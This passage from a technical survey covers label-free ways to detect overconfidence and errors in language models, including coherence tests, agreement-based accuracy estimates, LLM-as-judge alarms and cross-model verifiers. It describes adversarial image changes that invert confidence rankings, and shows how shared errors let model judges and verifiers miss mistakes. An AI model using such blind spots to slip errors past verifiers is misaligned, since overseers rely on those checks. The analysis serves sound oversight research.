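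In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a broader test on 15 recent models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, using a separate conversation for each event, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

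GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so resampling would have revealed little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks made the incoherence worse. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee or that a phone battery was at 70% significantly raised the guaranteed profit, and some of the seven remarks tested raised it about tenfold. The incoherence almost disappeared when the model saw all 14 events in one prompt, so testers should ask their questions in separate prompts, as different users would.

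This may help explain why reports of coherence differ. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence as normal when models receive each question separately, but *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two consistency checks.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every coherence check and still be poorly calibrated. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster whose probabilities are all consistent with one another but who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

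Post-training can produce this kind of error. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning moves the probabilities of answers A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0. They still add up to 1, so a coherence check misses the new overconfidence. Probabilities close to 0 and 1 can even make a model look more coherent, since they leave less room for small mismatches.

Coherence may still be a useful proxy for accuracy when comparing different models. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten checks on a range of models and found that the correlation depends heavily on the check. For a check on conditional probabilities, violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news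 articles. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models that failed the check more often tended to forecast better.

Some of this correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at both tasks, so changing one model's coherence may not change its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit together, which made them more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. They also note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

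### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Tests that use ordinary paraphrases and remarks may miss the worst failures. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that a strong engine evaluated differently after a rotation or reflection, they found up to nine times as many failures as in random positions.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) searched for small image changes that would raise a model's confidence in wrong answers and lower it in right ones. They kept only changes that left the model's answer exactly the same. They tested four models that answer questions about images, using three benchmarks and seven confidence scores, for a total of 84 combinations.

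The median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the original images, depending on the model and benchmark, but 0.09 or lower in every case on the altered images. Of the 84 combinations, 83 fell below chance on the altered images. An AUROC as low as 0.09 means wrong answers nearly always have higher confidence than right ones. One confidence filter let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously caught.

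These figures assume an attacker who knows which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested two of the scores against an attacker without that knowledge, and the scores' AUROC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. Both attacks used full access to the model, so the results don't show how often everyday image noise would have this effect, or whether post-training has it. The main results also don't cover stated confidence or self-consistency.

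The study shows that a model's answers can stay exactly the same while its confidence in them changes, even to the point of reversing their ranking. Checking that a model still gives its old answers after an update, or on a new kind of input, therefore doesn't show whether its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

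## Estimating accuracy from how often models agree

Measuring a model's average confidence requires no labels, so estimating its accuracy without labels would also give an estimate of its average overconfidence. One way to do this is to ask several models the same questions and count how often they agree. This estimate doesn't use the models' confidence, so training that raises confidence without changing any answers can't distort it. But it does depend on whether the models make the same mistakes.

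### Three models with independent errors

Suppose three models answer many yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, and each model is as accurate on that half as on the other. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't change the chance that another makes a mistake.

Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, they agree at the rate

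$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

which rearranges to

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that involve model 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only $p_1$:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 agree at rates of 0.74 (models 1 and 2), 0.66 (1 and 3) and 0.62 (2 and 3). Using only these rates, we can calculate the right side as 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so $2p_1 - 1$ is 0.8 and $p_1$ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two models.

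Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every model's answers doesn't change how often the models agree. The method therefore only works if we assume that the models do better than chance.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) derive this solution in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, but the problem is much older. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often different observers made mistakes in patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. Their algorithm estimates each observer's error rates from its current guesses about the true answers, revises those guesses by giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) gives the equations for both steps.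 Suppose two observers with an accuracy of 0.6 answer "yes" and one with an accuracy of 0.9 answers "no". On balanced questions, the odds of "yes" are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, a probability of 0.2, so the one reliable observer outweighs the other two.

### When models share mistakes

If the accuracies stay at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but all three models get the same 10% of questions wrong and their errors on the rest are independent, the agreement rates rise to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.74. The formula then gives accuracies of 0.995, 0.90 and 0.80. Each estimate is about ten points too high because the formula in effect treats the shared wrong answers as correct. An estimate of overconfidence based on these figures would be about ten points too low, which could hide the damage a developer is looking for.

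The formula can overestimate accuracy even when models share no misconceptions. Suppose three models know the answers to the same half of the questions and guess independently on the other half. Each has an accuracy of 0.75, and each pair agrees 75% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.85 because the models' errors all fall on the same hard questions.

Platanios and colleagues tested the assumption that classifiers make errors independently, using classifiers from NELL, a system that learned facts from web pages. The classifiers used different evidence, such as nearby verbs or adjectives, to judge, for example, whether "Monongahela" is a river. The error rates estimated from three classifiers under this assumption were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. Pairs of classifiers made mistakes together roughly nine times as often as they would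 if their errors were independent, even though NELL's developers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent.

Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the classifiers' errors are independent. Many combinations of individual and joint error rates can fit the same agreement rates, so they chose the combination with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell to 0.49 percentage points. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, it was 4.36 points with eight classifiers and 10.97 with four.

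Choosing the accuracies that make the models' errors least dependent doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. In the example where all three models get the same 10% of questions wrong, this method would pick the same inflated accuracies, because those accuracies fit the agreement rates without any dependence between errors.

Agreement rates can sometimes reveal that models' errors are dependent, as NELL's impossible estimates did. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a more sensitive sign, an irrational square root in the estimated accuracy. Such an estimate can't be exact, because accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of two whole numbers. But chance alone will usually produce such a root, since even independent errors rarely overlap in exactly the expected number of cases.

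### Questions that mostly have the same answer

Agreement is also misleading when models favour one answer. Two judges that each approve a random 90% of answers will agree 82% of the time by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can substantially overstate the consistency of language-model judges for this reason. Three models that always answer "yes" agree every time, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%, even if "yes" is right only 60% of the time.

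Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by using covariance, which measures how far two models' answers vary together. It is zero for models that always answer "yes". If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and errors are independent among questions with the same correct answer, the covariance is

$$R_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)$$

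Here $b$ is the fraction of questions whose answer is "yes" minus the fraction whose answer is "no", and $\pi_i$ is model $i$'s balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the "yes" questions and the "no" questions. When $b$ is unknown, Jaffe and colleagues estimate it from how three models' answers vary together. This correction still requires the models' errors to be independent.

### Alarms for model judges

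Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, which leaves the judges themselves unchecked. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a check that requires no assumption about how the judges' errors are related, but it gives only a warning, not an estimate of accuracy.

When two judges give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 40 of 100 verdicts, they make at least 40 errors between them, so they can't both be more than 80% accurate. A developer who requires 85% accuracy from each judge knows that at least one falls short, though not which one. Counting disagreements doesn't detect errors that both judges make on the same question.

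In the general version, the developer sets a minimum accuracy for each possible verdict. A program goes through every possible combination of how many times each verdict is the correct one, and the alarm goes off if no combination would let both judges meet the minimum. Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, in which GPT-4 and a human panel each chose answer A, answer B or a tie. The paper reports that the alarm goes off at a minimum of 50%. A longer version, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), reports that any minimum above 46% sets it off.

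The published counts contradict both claims. One grader chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. If all those verdicts were correct, the other grader would be right on 3 of the 4 A's, 10 of the 18 B's and all 3 ties. Both graders would then be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict, so the alarm should not have gone off. The reasoning behind such alarms is sound, but this example doesn't show that they detect bad graders in practice.

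### Disagreement between retrained copies

The models that know half the answers and guess the rest have an accuracy of 0.75, so they are wrong 25% of the time. They also disagree 25% of the time, so in this case the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, also found that two copies of an image classifier disagreed at a rate close to their average error rate. They trained a network twice on the same labelled images, changing only a random element such as the starting weights, and counted how often the two copies disagreed on new, unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, copies with different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of images and had an average error rate of 33.7%. Copies that were also trained on different images disagreed on 34.8% and had an error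 rate of 33.6%.

They explain the match by considering a vote among many such copies. Take all the yes-or-no questions on which a fraction $q$ of the copies answers "yes". If we pick two copies at random, the probability that one answers "yes" and the other "no" is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Now suppose the vote is calibrated, so "yes" is correct for a fraction $q$ of these questions. A random copy is wrong if it answers "no" when "yes" is correct, or "yes" when "no" is correct, which also has probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$. The two rates are equal for every $q$, so they are equal over all the questions.

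If 80% of the copies vote "yes" and "yes" is correct 80% of the time, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 0.32. If 95% vote "yes" but it is correct only 60% of the time, the disagreement rate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, while the error rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. The disagreement rate is much lower than the error rate in the second case because nearly all the copies make the same mistakes.

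The theorem also applies to a single model that answers each question twice, with self-consistency replacing the vote. The earlier model, which gives answer A with probability 0.6 when A is right 60% of the time, disagrees with itself on 48% of questions, and its error rate is also 48%. After reinforcement learning, it always answers A, so its disagreement falls to zero but its error rate falls only to 40%.

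A model's average self-consistency can't differ from its accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE) of self-consistency. Based on the ECEs that Zollo and colleagues measured for reasoning models, accuracy estimates from agreement between two samples would have been off by at most about 4 points on average in mathematics and 14 points on science and general-knowledge questions.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the vote is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly. They also show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the vote's confidence. The theorem therefore assumes that the model's uncertainty is right, much as estimating accuracy from average confidence does. Jiang and colleagues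 added a caveat about the need for labels after reading a draft of this criticism.

Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on a dataset that included images from another source. But the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement may still be a useful warning sign, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

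### Agreement on familiar and new questions

A way around the need for calibration is to measure how agreement changes between familiar data, which has labels, and new data, which doesn't. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement and accuracy often change in the same way. Their simplest method has four steps:

1. Several models answer the familiar and the new questions, and a program records how often each pair agrees on each set.
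2. A function called the probit, written $\Phi^{-1}$, rescales these rates so that they lie closer to a straight line.
3. A regression fits the line that predicts agreement on the new questions from agreement on the familiar ones.
4. The same line converts each model's accuracy on the familiar questions into an estimate for the new ones.

If the fitted line has slope $m$ and intercept $k$, the estimate is

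$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + k$$

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images would therefore have an estimated accuracy of 88% on foggy ones. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%.

A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others and needs at least three models. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold. $R^2$ measures how closely the agreement rates follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

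| New images | $R^2$ of the agreement line | Error, agreement line | Error, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

A poor fit is a sign, available without labels, that the estimates may be unreliable, as on the cancer and wildlife images. A good fit is weaker evidence that they are reliable. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement rates followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.839 while the slope for accuracy was 0.768, so the estimates were off by nearly 4 points.

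*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to large pretrained models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one base model tended to agree too much on new data. Starting each copy with a different random output layer fixed this, but shuffling the training examples or giving each copy a different subset of them didn't. On questions about Reddit posts, the average error was 3.5% of the true score with random output layers, 9.6% with shuffled examples and 13.9% with different subsets.

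Combining copies of different base models also worked on language tasks. On four sets of reading-comprehension questions, the refined method's average error was between 1.6% and 6.3% of the true score, compared with 4.0% to 24.4% for the confidence threshold. The main comparison left out data where the agreement rates didn't closely follow a line. The method was unreliable for pretrained image models that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task. The study didn't test long written answers.

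These conditions fit chat models poorly. Post-training normally keeps the base model's output layer, so copies of a chat model don't have the random output layers that made the method work. Few developers would post-train a large model several times just to compare the copies.

### When the training changes but the questions do not

Agreement-on-the-line predicts how a model's accuracy changes between two sets of questions, so after post-training a developer would still have to grade the model again on labelled questions before using the line to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled ones. Post-training on material that resembles the labelled questions could also raise accuracy on those questions without raising it elsewhere, and agreement might not change in the same way.

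Baek and colleagues came closest to testing a change in training when they applied the refined method to checkpoints from a single training run. The average error was 2.19 points on one new set of images and 3.61 on another. But those checkpoints were all trained on one task with one objective, while post-training changes both. The 2024 study did include two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna, which followed the same line as the other language models. However, the researchers first fine-tuned all of them on the test task, which may have removed some of the effects of instruction tuning.

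A more direct approach is to apply the three-model formula before and after one model's post-training, keeping the questions and the other two models fixed. Suppose the two comparison models have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, and the post-trained model's agreement falls from 0.74 to 0.68 with the first and from 0.66 to 0.62 with the second. If errors are still independent, both changes imply that its accuracy has dropped from 0.9 to 0.8. If its average confidence has also risen from 0.90 to 0.95, its average overconfidence has grown from zero to 15 percentage points.

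Using two comparison models also helps test, in part, whether the models' errors are independent. Suppose post-training used answers written by the comparison model with 0.8 accuracy, and agreement with that model rises to 0.78 while agreement with the other stays at 0.66. The 0.78 rate implies an accuracy of 0.97 and the 0.66 rate implies 0.90, so the errors can't all be independent. But if post-training teaches the model mistakes that both comparison models already make, both estimates can rise together, and the damage will look like an improvement.

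## Checking each answer with a second model

To find a model's wrong answers, a developer can have a second model, the verifier, assess each answer separately. Agreement rates can estimate the model's accuracy over many questions, but they don't show which answers are wrong. When a model repeats a mistake with high confidence, its own probabilities and samples don't reveal it, but a verifier that doesn't share the mistake still can. *PROVE* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, the AUROC was 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. GPT-5.4 was also the best verifier in the test, which may explain part of the difference, but every verifier did worst on its own answers.

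### Surprise and uncertainty

Gorbett and Jana give the verifier the question together with the first model's finished answer. The verifier writes nothing. In a single pass, it computes a probability for every possible token at each position in the answer. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) uses the probabilities of the tokens that the first model actually wrote:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

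Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability. CMP is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a high value means that the verifier finds the answer surprising. Cross-model entropy (CME) instead measures how uncertain the verifier is at each position, whichever token the first model wrote there:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\,\ln p_v(w \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

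The inner sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary.

Suppose the first model wrongly names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, and each city is one token. If the verifier gives Regina a probability of 0.94, Saskatoon 0.02 and a third city 0.04, CMP is 1/0.02 = 50, but CME is only 0.27. If the verifier spreads its probability evenly over ten cities, including Saskatoon, CMP is 10 and CME is 2.30. CMP therefore works best when the verifier gives the right answer a high probability. For a one-token answer, CME doesn't depend on which city the first model named, so it measures only the verifier's uncertainty about the question.

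### Results for small models

Gorbett and Jana tested seven instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They used MMLU, GSM8K, and TriviaQA both with and without a supporting text, with up to 2,000 questions in each setting. CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over all 15 pairs of models on MMLU, compared with 0.595 for the entropy of the first model's token probabilities.

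The table covers the pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points. It also includes semantic entropy, which needs ten samples from the first model but no verifier.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
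| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier's "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Verifier answers the question itself | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

The more expensive alternative is verifier answer agreement, in which the verifier answers the question itself and a program flags the first answer if the two differ. This score has only two values, so its AUROC is

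$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{differ} \mid \text{first answer wrong}) + P(\text{match} \mid \text{first answer right})\bigr]$$

When Qwen-7B checked Llama-1B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.985, which requires both probabilities to be at least 0.97. Two models rarely produce the same wrong number, and Qwen-7B solved 90% of these problems. The check takes a lot of compute because the verifier has to generate a whole solution one token at a time.

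On MMLU, CMP is almost as good as verifier answer agreement and takes much less compute. The answer there is a single letter, so the verifier's probability for that letter shows whether it would give the same answer. A GSM8K solution can run to 256 tokens, most of which are ordinary wording, but scoring only the final number didn't help. In a test on eight pairs, it had an AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.663 for the full solution. One likely reason is that the faulty reasoning is still in the verifier's context, which makes the resulting wrong number more probable.

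All seven models were already post-trained, so the results show that a verifier can find errors in post-trained models, but not how well it finds the errors that post-training added.

### When a verifier of the same size is enough

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a same-sized verifier from another family can work as well as a much stronger one. The highest AUROC, 0.896, came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B. Across model pairs, CMP's AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the verifier's accuracy advantage over the model it checked.

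But Qwen-7B was 15 points more accurate than OLMo-7B on these questions, despite being the same size. The correlation also leaves out the two pairs with nearly equal accuracy, where the AUROC was only 0.58. Recalculating the correlation from the published results with those pairs included gives 0.32, although 15 pairs are too few to establish a trend.

The verifier's own accuracy explains the MMLU results better. CMP's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.90 in the 11 pairs whose verifier got at least 62% of the questions right, and between 0.56 and 0.58 in the four pairs whose verifier got 56% or less. A verifier of the same size seems to be enough on multiple-choice questions if it is good at them. Using a verifier from a different family matters less than one might expect, since Llama-3-8B checking Llama-1B gave 0.938 on TriviaQA without a text, the highest CMP result in the study.

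On TriviaQA with a text, a larger lead in accuracy did help (rank correlation 0.63). The worst result came from Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B, which had accuracies of 65% and 64%. CMP's AUROC was 0.42, so right answers tended to look more surprising than wrong ones, while Mistral-7B's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that this happens because the two models fail on the same questions. Differences in wording may be a bigger cause, because CMP also penalises a correct answer that the verifier would have phrased differently. CME, which is less sensitive to phrasing, still had an AUROC of 0.77 for this pair.

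Every verifier in the study was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the study does not show whether CMP can check the strongest model available, for which every verifier is weaker.

### Combining disagreement with self-consistency

A verifier's answers can also supplement repeated sampling. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample responses $r$ from the model they are checking and responses $q$ from a set of comparison models. A function $s$ scores how similar two responses are in meaning. With bars for averages, they calculate two kinds of uncertainty:

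$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \overline{s(r, r')}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = \overline{s(r, r')} - \overline{s(r, q)}$$

$U_{\text{self}}$ is high when the model's own responses vary, and $U_{\text{cross}}$ is high when the model agrees with itself more than with the other models. For example, a model might always answer "Saskatoon" while the comparison models answer "Regina" 80% of the time and "Saskatoon" 20% of the time. If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different cities, $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and $U_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.8.

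The final score is the sum of the two. The self-similarity terms cancel, which leaves $1 - \overline{s(r, q)}$, the average disagreement between the model and the comparison set. The score will therefore be low for any mistake that most of the comparison models share.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Pooled over all models and tasks, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-consistency with the same number of samples. More samples from one model didn't make up the difference. In a separate test on TriviaQA, five answers, one from each model, gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, while twenty answers from a single model gave 0.71 to 0.84. In the main results, the gain on TriviaQA was smaller, with the average AUROC rising from 0.774 to 0.817.

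The improvement was smallest on TruthfulQA, where the average AUROC rose only from 0.533 to 0.557. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. But the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also the errors that different models are most likely to share, so the method's main assumption may fail here.

### How often models make the same mistake

A verifier that answers for itself misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The share of errors it misses is therefore

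$$P(\text{verifier wrong} \mid \text{first model wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for pairs of more accurate models.

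If a verifier also gets half of the first model's errors wrong, and the two models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the verifier misses 30% of the errors, compared with 17% if wrong choices were random. The match rate is higher in some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

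Some of this overlap comes from tempting wrong options rather than shared training, but a verifier misses the error in either case. Open-ended questions allow models to give a wider range of wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B on such questions. That figure is also lower because it counts questions that Llama answered correctly.

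In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models that are as accurate as these two. Two models that each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions have a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If they agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

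Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to models of comparable ability from other developers. Similarity also affects how models grade one another without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

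Later studies have found high error correlations on other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) did find a family effect among models that answer questions about images, whose errors correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure is harder to interpret, because an unexpected event produces an error for every forecaster, including well-calibrated ones.

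### Strong and weak verifiers

The most recent models make especially similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

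These figures give a rough idea of what different verifiers would catch. Suppose a judge with 92% accuracy gives 1,000 verdicts, 80 of them wrong, and we flag every verdict with which a second judge disagrees. There are only two possible verdicts, so when both judges are wrong they agree. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they are both wrong with probability

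$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

| Second judge | Wrong verdicts flagged, out of 80 | Right verdicts flagged, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The weaker judge catches more errors than the strong one, but 87% of its flags are false alarms. A verifier needs to be accurate as well as different from the model it checks. The weaker judge's flags might still be useful if a person or a more expensive system could check them all.

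Other evidence on weaker verifiers is mixed. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters still improved error detection for Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA. But on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and adding the others' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Tan and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845 by adding activations from a 3-billion-parameter verifier, but they needed labelled answers to train the probes.

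### When both models have the same damage

Shared training can hide the errors that a developer most wants to find. Take again the questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and suppose that both models start with those probabilities. CMP is 1/0.6 = 1.67 when the first model answers A and 1/0.4 = 2.5 when it answers B, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60. If reinforcement learning then makes both models always answer A, the verifier assigns every answer a probability of 1, including the 40% that are wrong, so CMP is always 1 and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

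Several common practices could lead both models to make the same mistake. Two developers may use the same pretraining text or example dialogues, which can teach both models the same misconception. Distillation can pass a larger model's confident errors to a model trained on its outputs. If a shared reward model scores a persuasive wrong answer highly, training will push both models towards that answer.

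Researchers have not yet shown how much each practice contributes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with post-training playing a part. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of post-training directly by fine-tuning three small models with GRPO, and the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But they trained only a small set of added weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about full-scale training with shared data or rewards.

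Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the correlation among the strongest models. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, every model that is always right will be marked wrong on those same questions. For judges with a measured error rate of 8%, this could account for half of the measured errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among small models, but small models make many more real errors than the strongest models do.

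Choosing a verifier from another company is only a partial safeguard. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Using a model's own base version as the verifier avoids damage from post-training, but the base version still has any misconceptions from pretraining.

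Unlabelled outputs can help a little in choosing the second model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by how well a compression program could shorten two responses together. Responses that share patterns take less space when compressed together than separately. After correcting for how often each character appears, they tested whether this measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The most dissimilar fifth of model pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs. However, the partial rank correlation was only −0.22, and the overlap measure counts only what exceeds the typical overlap among the other models, so a mistake that nearly every model makes would hardly register.

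## Comparing a model with its version before post-training

A base model differs from its post-trained version only in the training suspected of causing damage, so it is the most direct reference for finding that damage. It is also often better calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up subset of the MMLU exam, of 0.021 for the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.253 for the post-trained version. These figures imply that average confidence rose from about 0.65 to 0.96, while accuracy rose only from 65% to 71%. Better answers therefore justified about 6 points of the 31-point rise in confidence, but we need an answer key to see this. Without one, we see only the rise and have to work out how much of it is learning and how much is damage.

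### Confidence in the same answer

A base model's confidence normally refers to its own answer, which may not be the answer we want to check. Suppose the base model's answer for the capital of Saskatchewan is Saskatoon, with a confidence of 0.6, and the post-trained model's answer is Regina, with a confidence of 0.95. If the base model's probabilities are correct, the chance that Regina is right is at most 0.4, not 0.6.

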